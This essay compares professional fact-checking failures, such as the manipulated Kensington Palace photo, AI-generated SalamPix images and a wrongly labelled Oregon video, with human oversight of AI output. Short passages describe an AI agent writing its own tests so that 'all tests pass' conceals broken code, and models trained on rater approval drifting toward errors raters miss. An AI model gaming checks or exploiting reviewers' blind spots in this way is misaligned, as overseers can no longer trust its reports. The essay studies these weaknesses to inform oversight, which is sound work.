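# What professional fact-checking failures reveal about human oversight of persuasive AI output

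## How journalists verify evidence and how people oversee AI output

Verification means establishing whether a piece of evidence is what it purports to be before anyone relies on it. Verifiers are people who do this for a living, such as fact-checkers, photo editors and open-source investigators (who piece events together from public material such as posts, maps and satellite images). Overseers, whose job is newer but looks similar, accept, reject or correct the output of AI systems. Some of that output is persuasive, meaning that it makes a person more likely to accept its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Verifiers have had about a century of practice, and news organisations publish corrections when they get things wrong, so their record could help predict how overseers will do, provided the two jobs are alike in the ways that matter.

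### Three jobs called fact-checking

The oldest form of fact-checking happens before publication. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) traces the first dedicated departments to *Time* and *The New Yorker* in the 1920s, where checkers confirmed the details in writers' drafts. By the 1980s, the big American newsweeklies employed roughly one checker for every three or four correspondents. *Time* and *Newsweek* closed their departments in 1996. Most daily newspapers never had one and left the work to reporters and copy editors.

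Most people now use "fact-checking" to mean taking a claim already in circulation, often a politician's, and publishing a verdict on it with the evidence attached. FactCheck.org started in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007. *From Public Reason to Public Health*, a study based on interviews with 39 fact-checkers, puts the number of such organisations worldwide at nearly 400 in 2021.

Journalists also check images and video that strangers post online. A newsroom may need to confirm that a clip of an explosion is real before broadcasting it, and a fact-checking outlet may want to debunk the same clip after it goes viral under a false caption. Both tasks require largely the same skills. According to *From Public Reason to Public Health*, checks of social media content grew from 5% of fact-checkers' global output in 2016 to about two-thirds in 2020. This work is also where verifiers most often encounter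 synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI made or substantially altered.

### What a verifier asks about a picture

First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists in this work, taught them to investigate five things: whether they are looking at the original, who created it, when, where and why. (It labels the question about the original "provenance". The word more often means the whole record of where an item came from, who handled it and how it was changed.)

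Suppose an account posts a photograph of a flooded railway platform with the caption "Harwick Central, 8 this morning". Both the town and the picture are fictional. The verifier starts with a reverse image search, which finds web pages containing all or part of the same picture. If the picture appears in a 2019 story about another city, the verifier can reject the caption within a minute. Here the search finds nothing older. The account belongs to a woman who has posted from Harwick for years. She answers a message, says she took the picture herself, and sends the next two frames from her phone. Metadata would normally show when the picture was taken, but most platforms remove it on upload, so the verifier checks the time against rainfall records and the station clock in the frame. The tiling and the exit sign match older pictures of the station. The woman's earlier posts show that she commutes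 through the station, which would explain why she took the picture.

The photo checklist from First Draft (2017) grades answers by degree of certainty. Signs, architecture and clothing that suggest a broad region count for less than landmarks matched to exact coordinates on a map. A verifier can be certain that a picture is the original but only 60% sure of when and where it was taken. Sometimes verifiers cannot reach a conclusion. In the Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, David Michael Lamb of the Canadian broadcaster CBC describes a video his team had that supposedly showed North Korean soldiers in Russian uniforms. The team thought it might well be true but could not confirm it, because the picture was poor and everything took place inside a nondescript building.

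Fact-checkers rely heavily on searching for older copies of an image. In *Image, Tell me your story!*, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) collected 1,676 images that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated between 2019 and 2023. About 86% of their articles mentioned reverse image search, while about 2% mentioned working out the location from visual clues. These figures count only what the articles mention, so they probably understate methods that fact-checkers tend not to write about. Reverse image search suits recycled pictures, such as a 2013 picture of an American plane in the Philippines that circulated in 2021 as an Indian evacuation flight from Kabul.

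Reverse image search is much less useful against a picture that AI generated from scratch. It may find no matches, just as it would for a genuine photograph taken an hour ago. Asking when and where someone took the picture also assumes that someone used a camera. Melissa Goldin of the Associated Press told the Review of Journalism that she used to ask whether a video was misrepresented or edited, and now has to ask, "Is it even a real video to begin with?" Lamb's team has gone back to tracking down whoever shot the footage. Content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, offer a technical way to check where it came from.

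### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes, its output or the setting create a risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual three levels of involvement: a person in the loop approves every decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The person in the loop is most like a verifier, because both have to make a decision about the individual item in front of them.

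The simplest form of human oversight is rating a chatbot's answers. A rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on many of these choices. If the question is about a drug dose and the rater isn't a pharmacist, a fluent answer with the wrong dose may look better than a halting one with the right dose. Training on that choice then rewards the model for the error.

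An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, might be asked to fix a fault in a payment system. It edits eleven files, runs the tests and submits the change with a summary, and a human engineer decides whether to accept it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats authorising consequential actions like this as one part of what "human in the loop" has come to mean, alongside preventing unintended harm and supplying feedback for training. The engineer can run the code, an advantage that a photo editor checking a photograph lacks. But the agent may have written some of the tests, and "all tests pass" can be true of a change that breaks something no test covers.

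The stakes are clearest in medicine and law, where AI drafts a judgment and a professional signs it. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software scans a CT image of the head for bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability. A radiologist compares this with the image and can override it. In law, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private settlement of disputes, offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction cases argued on documents alone. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties first confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record, and a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues it. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35–45%.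 Some of the savings presumably come from the arbitrator not having to build the award from scratch, which is also how reviewing a case differs from deciding it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes interpreting the output correctly and being free to disregard or reverse it. The rules for high-risk systems were postponed in 2026 and now start to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes.

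### Two kinds of error

Verifiers and overseers can make two kinds of error. They can treat fake or wrong material as sound (false acceptance), or treat authentic or correct material as fake or wrong (false rejection). How many of each a person makes depends partly on the base rate, the share of examined items that are fake or wrong.

It also depends on the person's sensitivity and response bias, terms that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) borrow from signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell errors from sound output. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence of one. A change in response bias is easy to mistake for a change in sensitivity.

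Imagine a verifier who receives 1,000 items, of which 100 are fake. At her usual level of suspicion she catches 84% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 16% of the authentic items. Then she lets an embarrassing fake through and becomes warier. Her eye is no sharper than before, so all she can do is reject on weaker evidence. She now catches 98% of the fakes and throws out half of the authentic items. (The figures are illustrative, but they fit the standard model, in which the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of item and the two curves stay the same distance apart.)

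| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake (100 items)** | False acceptance: 16 before, 2 after | Correct rejection: 84 before, 98 after |
| **Authentic (900 items)** | Correct acceptance: 756 before, 450 after | False rejection: 144 before, 450 after |

Fourteen fewer fakes get through, but the journalist rejects 306 more authentic items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a newsroom with video of a war crime will judge it differently from one with a picture of a celebrity's coat. To reduce both errors at once, the journalist would need better evidence or more skill at assessing it.

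The base rate matters more than one might expect. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were fake, the same verifier at her usual setting would reject about 8 fakes and 158 authentic items, so roughly 95% of her rejections would be mistakes. A colleague who accepted everything without looking would be right 99% of the time. A single accuracy figure is therefore nearly useless unless one also knows what share of the items were fake.

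The table has no column for "can't tell", which was the outcome for Lamb's soldiers. A newsroom that can't tell can usually decline to run the picture. An overseer has a similar option only if there is somebody to pass the case to.

### Two biases

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or accepting evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes. An editor who has spent the morning reading flood warnings will need less convincing about the platform at Harwick than one who hasn't. The bias can produce both kinds of error in the table, because it makes editors more lenient towards items that fit their beliefs and stricter towards items that don't. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a research review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), describes confirmation bias as a marked influence on how people receive deepfakes, though the review discusses users in general, not professionals.

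Automation bias means giving a machine's verdict more weight than its reliability warrants. The AI Act's wording is looser and covers any tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. That could include usually deferring to a system that is right 99 times in 100, which may be sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms from older research on aviation and monitoring tasks: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. The second form also occurs in medicine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when the person is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative.

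The bias affects verifiers and overseers differently. A verifier may use a detector, software that estimates whether AI made or altered an item, as a second opinion on material from elsewhere. Trusting the detector too much can lead the verifier to accept a fake item or reject an authentic one. An overseer is often reviewing the machine's own verdict, so trusting the machine too much leads to accepting verdicts that are wrong.

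### What the comparison needs

Trained verifiers, whose reputations depend on getting it right, make certain errors for certain reasons. The argument from journalism to AI oversight is roughly that overseers do similar work, so they will probably make similar errors, and what helps verifiers will probably help them too. This holds only if the two groups' tasks, causes of error and working conditions are alike.

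The comparison between journalists and AI overseers may not hold because their tasks differ. A journalist verifying an item mostly asks where it came from, whereas an overseer usually knows the source and has to judge whether the output is right. A draft award with forty citations also contains arguments for its own conclusion, which a photograph does not. Both jobs could still depend on the same skill, such as looking for independent evidence instead of studying the item harder.

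The same error rate can have different causes. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring down into whether the person has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. A verifier might accept a fake because no original exists to compare it with, while a radiologist might accept a wrong report because she didn't look, even though the bleed was visible. Both are false acceptances, but a better search engine wouldn't help the radiologist. If the causes differ, remedies that work in newsrooms may not work for overseeing AI output, even where the failure rates match.

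Working conditions include time, feedback and the base rate. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, by the Dutch investigator Henk van Ess, offers separate checks for someone with thirty seconds, someone with five minutes and someone running a deep investigation. An overseer could have any amount of time in that range. Feedback means whether people find out that they were wrong, and how soon. The base rate also has to be comparable, as the arithmetic above shows.

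The last is an opponent who adapts. Forgers learn what gives them away, and image generators improve regardless. Van Ess recalls a seasoned fact-checker who declared an AI-generated image authentic because the hand in it had five fingers, a test that had worked until generators began drawing hands correctly. An overseer's methods could become less reliable in much the same way even if no one intends to deceive, because training a model on raters' approval pushes it towards whatever raters approve of, including errors they can't spot.

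## Published cases of newsrooms accepting fakes or rejecting real footage

News organisations that get a picture wrong usually publish something about the error, such as a withdrawal notice, an editor's note or a full article. For four errors between March 2024 and October 2026, these documents are detailed enough to trace the item from its supplier to the wording of the correction. In three, a newsroom or agency accepted an image or video that it should have refused. In the fourth, a newsroom told its readers that authentic footage was a deepfake.

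General news desks, picture desks and photo agencies made all four errors. None of the published accounts describes a dedicated fact-checking team clearing the item beforehand, although the German broadcaster DW's team investigated one afterwards. The cases are therefore better evidence about ordinary newsroom checking than about specialists.

### The Kensington Palace photograph

On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace issued a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children to mark Mother's Day. The palace told news organisations that Prince William had taken it earlier that week. Interest was unusually high because the princess had undergone abdominal surgery in January and had not appeared in public since December. The main news agencies sent the picture to their clients, and news media used it widely.

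Social media users began pointing out inconsistencies in the picture the same day. Tobitt (2024), in *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo*, reports that the Associated Press (AP), Agence France-Presse (AFP), Getty and Reuters all issued kill notices late that evening, telling clients to stop using it. AP wrote, "At closer inspection it appears that the source has manipulated the image." AFP cited only "an editorial issue" and told clients to take the picture off their online services immediately. PA Media, the British agency, first asked the palace for an explanation and withdrew the picture on Monday morning when none came. The princess then apologised, saying that she occasionally experimented with editing.

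The agencies have not described what they checked before they released the picture. PA Media said it had issued the image "in good faith". Picture editors at Reuters later pointed out that part of a sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan did not line up, so at least one flaw was visible in the file the agencies already had. The agencies could also answer most of the questions that First Draft teaches verifiers to ask, including who took the picture and when, but every answer came from the palace. They did not have the unedited original, which the palace later refused to release.

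Whether this counts as a false acceptance depends on what the agencies were vouching for. AP allows only cropping and minor adjustments of tone and colour, so by that standard the agencies accepted a picture they should have refused. But AP stressed that there was no suggestion the image was fake, and nobody has shown that it was misleading about whether the princess had posed with her children. A kill notice can't convey this difference, because clients have to drop a retouched family portrait just as they would an invented one.

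### SalamPix and the chain of photo agencies

Kensington Palace supplied its photograph directly to the agencies that distributed it. But the fake pictures of Iran that reached European newsrooms in early 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, first passed through several companies, each relying on the one before it.

SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, supplied the pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them on to other agencies' databases. According to DW's account, *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), the German magazine *Der Spiegel* got its pictures through the agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images. RTL Nieuws, a Dutch news service, got three through ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands. DW had also used SalamPix pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, which summarises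 *Der Spiegel*'s investigation, adds *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern* and several others to the list.

#### How trust passes along the chain

Agencies receive too many pictures to examine each one. Paul Melcher, who has worked in photo licensing and visual technology for more than 20 years, writes in the trade publication Kaptur that ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies. Spending thirty seconds on each would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Agencies therefore vet a supplier when they take it on, then treat whatever it sends as already verified. A newsroom trusts pictures from dpa Picture Alliance, which trusts those from Abaca, which trusts those from SalamPix.

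This arrangement can make a picture seem better checked than it is. Suppose three companies in a row examine every picture, and each independently catches 90% of the fakes. One fake in 1,000 gets past all three. If only the first company examines the pictures and the other two rely on its judgement, one fake in ten gets through. If the first company vetted the supplier years ago and no longer looks at individual pictures, every fake gets through. The 90% is illustrative, but the pattern holds for any figure. A picture in several agencies' databases may also look as if several agencies have confirmed it, even when they all got it from the same place.

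German law gives newsrooms a further reason to rely on agencies. Under a doctrine known as *Agenturprivileg*, or agency privilege, a publisher that runs material from a recognised news agency without checking it again is generally not liable if the material turns out to be false. According to Kaptur, the doctrine comes from about fifty years of court rulings and has no statute behind it. The Federal Constitutional Court endorsed it on the ground that publishers could not report fully and promptly if they had to verify every item themselves. The protection has limits:

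- It ends once the publisher has concrete reasons to doubt the material.
- After a correction or kill notice, the publisher has to remove the material quickly.
- The more a false report could damage someone's reputation, the more care the publisher owes, even with an agency's name on the material.

Melcher is an industry commentator, not a lawyer, but Baig and Kietzmann describe the basic rule in much the same way. The rule means that a German picture editor who doesn't check an agency picture usually runs little legal risk, but it doesn't make the picture any more likely to be real.

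#### How the fakes came to light

Belga, the Belgian news agency, raised the first doubts and alerted ANP. ANP checked the metadata and the images, found several signs that pictures were not authentic, and removed about 1,000 SalamPix photographs from its database. It also warned RTL Nieuws, which took down its three pictures and published an explanation identifying them. Other agencies blocked SalamPix or sent kill notices to their clients.

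ANP removed all of the supplier's pictures, so the figure of 1,000 is not a count of fakes. *Der Spiegel* had five suspicious SalamPix images examined by Neuramancer, a German forensics company. The Decoder reports that Neuramancer classified three as probably AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier seen from above, the supreme leader Ali Khamenei with his son, and an embassy building in Niger. It found traces of Flux 2, an AI image tool, in a picture of an explosion in Tehran, and nothing suspicious in the fifth picture, of Iranian schoolgirls. Because all five were already under suspicion, the results are weak evidence about the rest of the 1,000, but ANP probably removed some authentic photographs.

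In 2006, Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj after finding that he had thickened the smoke in a picture of Beirut. An agency that has trusted a source without checking each picture has no quick way to tell which ones are authentic.

Some of the fakes contained flaws that anyone could have seen by zooming in. Baig and Kietzmann circle nine in one street scene, supposedly the aftermath of a missile strike on Tehran. The writing on a wall and a car is not in any language, straight walls bulge outwards, and a car and a bus match no existing model. Another picture, captioned as security forces firing on protesters on 8 January 2026, shows a gunman with two different shoes and part of his hand missing. Baig and Kietzmann call the flaws in the street scene unmistakable, but they already had reason to distrust the pictures they were examining. An editor choosing from a page of thumbnails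 might have noticed nothing odd. The flaws are good evidence that a closer look would have raised doubts, but weaker evidence that the editors were careless by the standards of their job.

#### Replies and corrections

Jean-Michel Psaila, the head of Abaca Press, conceded that the supplier, SalamPix, had done sloppy work, which leaves open what Abaca itself had checked. An Iranian photographer admitted putting pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the country's armed forces, into the agency's system without labelling them. Neither The Decoder nor DW reports a statement from SalamPix as a company.

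The photographer's admission may not account for all of the fakes. The Guards seem unlikely to have made a propaganda picture of Iranian security forces shooting at protesters, so some of the material may have come from elsewhere.

DW removed every SalamPix picture from its publications and added a correction to each article it had changed. *Der Spiegel* removed several pictures and promised an internal review. Who should have caught the fakes remained in dispute. After an industry meeting in June, the picture suppliers' German trade association, BVPA, adopted a position paper, *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026). The paper argues that nobody can guarantee that every image is authentic. It says suppliers check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, but verification and the final decision to publish remain a central task of newsrooms' picture desks. Agency privilege,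 however, lets those desks rely on the agency.

Some German magazines have reportedly gone further and asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake. In Kaptur, Melcher objects that publishers would then have no incentive to look closely. He prefers the existing arrangement, in which everyone in the chain shares responsibility and so has a reason to check. The SalamPix case counts against this view, because responsibility was already shared and apparently nobody in the chain looked hard at the pictures until Belga raised the alarm.

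### Fox News and the food-aid videos

On 31 October 2025, as a government shutdown threatened payments from SNAP, the American food-aid programme, Fox News Digital published a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". Its evidence included several AI-generated videos, which Fox took directly from TikTok rather than from a news agency. In one, a mother insisted that taxpayers had to support her children. In another, a woman with seven children asked how she was supposed to feed them.

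TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints* compares the original story with the version that replaced it by the end of that weekend. The original, written by a freelance production assistant, reported that a Fox News contributor had discussed one of the videos on her YouTube channel and called it "insane". Readers may have taken her reaction as a sign that the video was real, although she had presumably seen only the same clip as everyone else.

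Fox gave the rewritten story the headline "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral" and deleted the contributor's comments. In an editor's note, it acknowledged that the article had covered videos that "appear to have been generated by AI without noting that". Fox thus admitted only to a missing label, but the original story had claimed that real people were threatening to rob shops, and the fake videos were much of the evidence for that claim.

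It is unknown what, if anything, Fox checked before publication, or who spotted the error. Fox did not immediately respond to TheWrap's request for comment. The original story called one of the women "the user", which suggests that nobody at Fox knew her name or had spoken to her. Some SNAP recipients were no doubt angry about the shutdown, which made the videos plausible but was no reason to think that these particular women were real.

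### The upside-down flag in Minneapolis

Oregon Journalism Project made the opposite error in *Deepfake of Washington County, Oregon, Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide*, an article of 19 October 2026 about a video that turned out to be real. Nafisa Fai, a Somali immigrant and county commissioner who was running to chair the county's board, had given a speech to young people at a community event in Minneapolis on 10 October. Five days later End Wokeness, an X account with 3.9 million followers, posted 26 seconds of the speech. An American flag hung upside down behind her, often a form of political protest, and the post presented the flag as proof that she and people like her were not Americans. Commenters called for her deportation.

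The Oregon Journalism Project, a local news outlet, interviewed Fai on 16 October. She did not remember checking which way up the flag was, but said she would never display it upside down. A supporter of her campaign then gave the outlet a second video of the event, showing the flag the right way up. Hoodo Mohamed, who had been at the event, also told the outlet that the flag was displayed correctly. The outlet's article added that newspapers had identified End Wokeness as a source of false claims about Haitian refugees eating pets. On this basis, the outlet called the viral video a deepfake.

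The article mentions no technical examination of either clip or search for a full recording. Somali TV Minnesota had filmed and broadcast a full recording of the event, as Gibbs (2026) reported for *Newsweek* in December in *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*. A caption in The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) identifies the End Wokeness clip as coming from Somali TV video. Asking First Draft's opening question, whether one is looking at the original, would have led to the broadcaster.

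The outlet was also inconsistent about the source of its own evidence, crediting the second clip to Fai herself in the article and to a campaign supporter in the retraction.

Oregon Journalism Project published that retraction, *Editor's Note, October 20*, the day after the article. Readers had asked about the conflicting images, and the outlet had then obtained new ones showing that the flag had been upside down. It took the article down and said it regretted the error. It named the supporter's clip as the source of the conflict, but did not explain what anyone had done to check that clip or how the flag came to be the right way up in it. The Daily Chronicle describes the image that the outlet published as manipulated, but none of these accounts establishes who altered it. In a 22 October interview with Your Oregon News, which Gibbs cites, Fai denied sending an altered image or deliberately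 standing in front of an upside-down flag.

The outlet made two errors in one judgement, rejecting an authentic clip and accepting a misleading one. It was right to be wary of End Wokeness, which had spread false claims before, but such an account can still post a genuine video that somebody else recorded. The other clip came from a supporter of the candidate, who also had an interest in the outcome, yet the outlet seems to have been much less suspicious of it. Even without the broadcast, it could have reported that the two videos conflicted and that it did not know which was right.

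Other newsrooms then relied on the outlet, much as newsrooms had relied on photo agencies in the SalamPix case. Lookout Eugene-Springfield, another Oregon news site, republished the article on 20 October and withdrew it the same day, according to its *Editor's note* (2026). Axios, a national news site with a Portland edition, published its own story about a "doctored video" and also withdrew it. According to the opinion column *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. 'Proof'* (Slager, 2026), Axios indicated that it had learned of the pictures of the correctly displayed flag from the Oregon Journalism Project. A reader who saw the claim in all three places could have mistaken it for three separate findings.

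### What the accounts establish about causes

Missing provenance, time pressure and confirmation bias could each plausibly explain a newsroom's mistake. The published accounts contain some direct evidence for the first two but almost none for confirmation bias.

| | Missing provenance | Time pressure | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kensington Palace** | Documented: the palace would not release the original | Inferred from the picture's release and withdrawal within a day | No evidence |
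| **SalamPix** | Documented: a photographer left state material unlabelled | DW cites speed and volume in general terms | No evidence |
| **Fox News** | Inferred: the story did not name a speaker it quoted | No evidence | Inferred from the story's angle |
| **Oregon flag video** | A broadcast existed, but the outlet apparently had not found it | Doubtful: the article came four days after the viral post | Inferred from the unequal treatment of the two clips |

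The provenance problems differed and call for different remedies. The agencies handling SalamPix's pictures could not have learned from the files that some came from the Revolutionary Guards' platform, because the photographer had not labelled them. A reliable record of origin attached to each picture might have helped. In Oregon, the original broadcast was available, and the outlet needed someone to look for it.

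Baig and Kietzmann attribute DW's mistake partly to volume. The broadcaster receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, and journalists have to sort through them quickly when news breaks. This is a good explanation for why nobody examines every picture on arrival, but a weaker one for the pictures DW published, which must have been a small fraction of the total. A website that publishes 200 agency pictures a day (again an invented number) could spend thirty seconds on each in less than two hours.

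Time pressure is also a poor explanation for errors that last. DW's team reviewed older SalamPix pictures and found one with deformed hands and a distorted face, captioned as a protest in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022. If the picture dates from then, it went unchallenged for more than three years. Haste might explain why somebody first accepted it, but not why nobody looked again. A newsroom that treats agency material as already verified has little reason to recheck it.

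Nobody involved in the four cases has publicly admitted to confirmation bias, meaning that they believed an item because it suited them. Slager accuses Axios of wanting a partisan story but offers no evidence of what its editors were thinking. One could just as easily argue that Fox believed its videos because they fitted a familiar complaint about welfare. Both explanations may be true, but the same mistakes could also have come from an inexperienced writer, an editor who never saw the story, or ordinary trust in a witness who sounded sure of herself. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the Oregon outlet would have treated a similar clip from the opposing campaign, which can't be learned from a correction.

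The organisations at fault wrote the corrections themselves, so they had good reason to state plainly what was wrong with an item but less reason to describe a sloppy decision in detail. The Fox note and the Oregon retraction do not describe any checks made before publication. DW disclosed more, but it concentrated on the flaws in the pictures and the volume of material, and did not explain how its editors chose a particular photograph.

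These cases are all failures, so even a full account of each decision would not establish what caused them. The same agencies, with the same volume of pictures and the same trust in their suppliers, also handled many thousands of authentic photographs and presumably stopped some fakes. If they made those correct decisions under the same conditions, a rushed desk in a failed case doesn't show that the rush was to blame. Finding the cause requires comparing failures with successes, or changing the conditions and observing the results.

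### How common such errors are

The four cases do not give an error rate either, because none includes a count of the items that newsrooms handled correctly. In Kaptur, Melcher suggests, without giving a source, that the chain of checks works for about 99.9% of images. At ANP's volume, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 60 bad images a day.

He also argues that the system almost always catches its own mistakes, and he has good examples. In 2008 AFP distributed a photograph from the Revolutionary Guards with an extra missile added, and *The New York Times* exposed it within a day. But we cannot tell from a list of exposed fakes how many others were never caught. In the Kensington, SalamPix and Oregon cases, outsiders (social media users, another news agency and readers) raised doubts before the organisations at fault corrected themselves. An error that was harder to see, or in a story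 with fewer readers, might never have been noticed.

False rejections are especially likely to stay hidden. If a newsroom wrongly decides a video is fake and doesn't run it, there is usually nothing to correct, and the person who sent it may never learn why. The Oregon case became public because the outlet published its verdict and images from the event could prove it wrong. Most false rejections probably involve neither a published verdict nor images that could disprove it. Published corrections therefore make it look as though newsrooms accept fakes much more often than they reject real material, whether or not they do.

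Asking newsrooms directly avoids some of this, since they may report errors they never publicly corrected. Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover surveyed 534 people across the German image industry in 2026. According to Kaptur, 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The increase could reflect more fakes getting through, or newsrooms becoming better at noticing them afterwards. The survey counts outlets rather than pictures, so an outlet that ran one fake counts the same as one that ran fifty. An outlet that never noticed its mistake counts as having made none.

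## What correction records and agreement studies say about error rates

The simplest way to estimate how often professional verifiers are wrong is to divide the number of corrections they issue by the number of items they publish. European fact-checkers issue about one correction per 100 fact checks, and about one serious correction per 500. These figures are not error rates, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and the organisation admitted.

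### What the counts contain

*Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined all 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association with its own code. Its appendix, *Published fact checks and corrections by EFCSN signatories* (2026), lists each member's output and corrections since 2013, totalling 1,555 corrections on about 156,000 fact checks. The researchers also classified a random sample of 299 corrections from 2024 and 2025. Most were factual updates that left the conclusion unchanged (57%) or fixes to typing and style (21%). Only 19% changed the verdict or the method behind it. Applying that share to all 1,555 corrections gives the figure of roughly one in 500 fact checks.

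Correction rates vary widely among the members. CORRECTIV, in Germany, has 231 corrections on 2,232 fact checks, Maldita.es, in Spain, has 3 on 10,466, and Teyit, in Turkey, has none on 5,887. If these were error rates, CORRECTIV would be about 360 times as error-prone as Maldita.es, which is hard to believe when both do similar work under the same code. An organisation's output explained only about 2% of the variation in correction rates. Brautović and colleagues suggest that transparency, editorial workflow, resources and journalistic culture could explain the differences, and they stress that their figures measure openness about corrections, not the total number of errors.

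The codes of conduct don't settle the matter. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers worldwide, sets out 31 criteria in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, five of them on corrections:

- The organisation must have a corrections policy that readers can easily find.
- The policy must define what it covers and how the organisation handles major mistakes, especially those that change a conclusion.
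- When someone provides credible evidence of a mistake worth correcting, the organisation must correct it openly and try to reach the people who saw the original.
- Readers must be told that they can report breaches of the code to the IFCN.
- If the fact-checkers belong to a media company, the parent company needs an honest corrections policy too.

Under these criteria, an organisation must correct an error once it receives credible evidence of it. It does not have to look for its own errors or record who found them. A fact-checker with few readers, or readers who rarely complain, could follow the code fully and still correct almost nothing. Of the 62 EFCSN members, 61 had a published policy, but 19 published no corrections between January 2024 and mid-October 2025.

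In *AI journalism mistakes*, Tobitt (2026) lists the "main cases" in which the use of AI in journalism has gone wrong, and asks readers of Press Gazette, a British trade publication, to send in any she has missed. The list includes a quotation in The New York Times that was really an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views, and a column in the Mississippi Free Press by an author who did not exist. It also includes articles that the Australian site Crikey took down because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, which broke the site's rules whether or not the articles contained errors.

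A list of main cases omits minor ones by design, and this one would also exclude a fact-checker who reached a wrong verdict without using AI. Like the four newsroom cases, it lacks a count of correct decisions. Whether a case is detected can also depend on luck. In the Mississippi case, the outlet became suspicious only when the supposed author sent an invoice in a different name. If the names had matched, the case might never have been listed.

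### Errors that nobody corrects

Correction records alone can't show how many errors go uncorrected. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, therefore asked people quoted or described in newspaper stories whether the stories were accurate. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, he reports that these sources found at least one error in over 59% of local news and feature stories from 22 American newspapers. In a follow-up, he traced 1,220 stories that sources had called factually wrong and found that the newspapers had published corrections for 23 of them, slightly under 2%.

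Only about one source in ten reported the errors, so the newsroom never learned of most of them. Some sources who stayed silent thought the mistake was too small to matter, and others thought complaining was futile or feared reprisals. In the 130 cases where sources said they had told the newspaper about an error, it published only four corrections.

These studies are about twenty years old and cover ordinary news stories, not fact checks. Sources can also be wrong about what counts as an error. Still, the studies show that errors can far outnumber corrections. If European fact-checkers corrected their serious mistakes as rarely as those newspapers corrected flawed stories, one serious correction per 500 fact checks would mean that about 10% of fact checks were seriously wrong. If they corrected every serious mistake, only 0.2% would be. The first assumption is probably much too pessimistic,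 but the correction counts are compatible with either.

A correction count can also rise without any change in accuracy. After the American broadcaster NPR adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. Its journalists are very unlikely to have started making about twenty times as many mistakes.

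### Comparing verdicts on the same claim

Another approach is to compare two organisations' verdicts on the same claims. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is presumably wrong, even if neither organisation publishes a correction.

In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared 1,178 PolitiFact articles with 325 from *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, all about statements by the 2016 American presidential candidates. Two people labelled which statements matched. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues report the result in *FACTors* (2025), alongside that of a Brazilian study by Lelo. The largest comparison is *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2023), for which Lee, Xiong and colleagues gathered 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, an American site that investigates rumours. They used software to match claims with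 similar wording.

| Study | Organisations and period | Overlapping checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*, 2013–2016 | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 election | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 | 749 | 521 (70%) |

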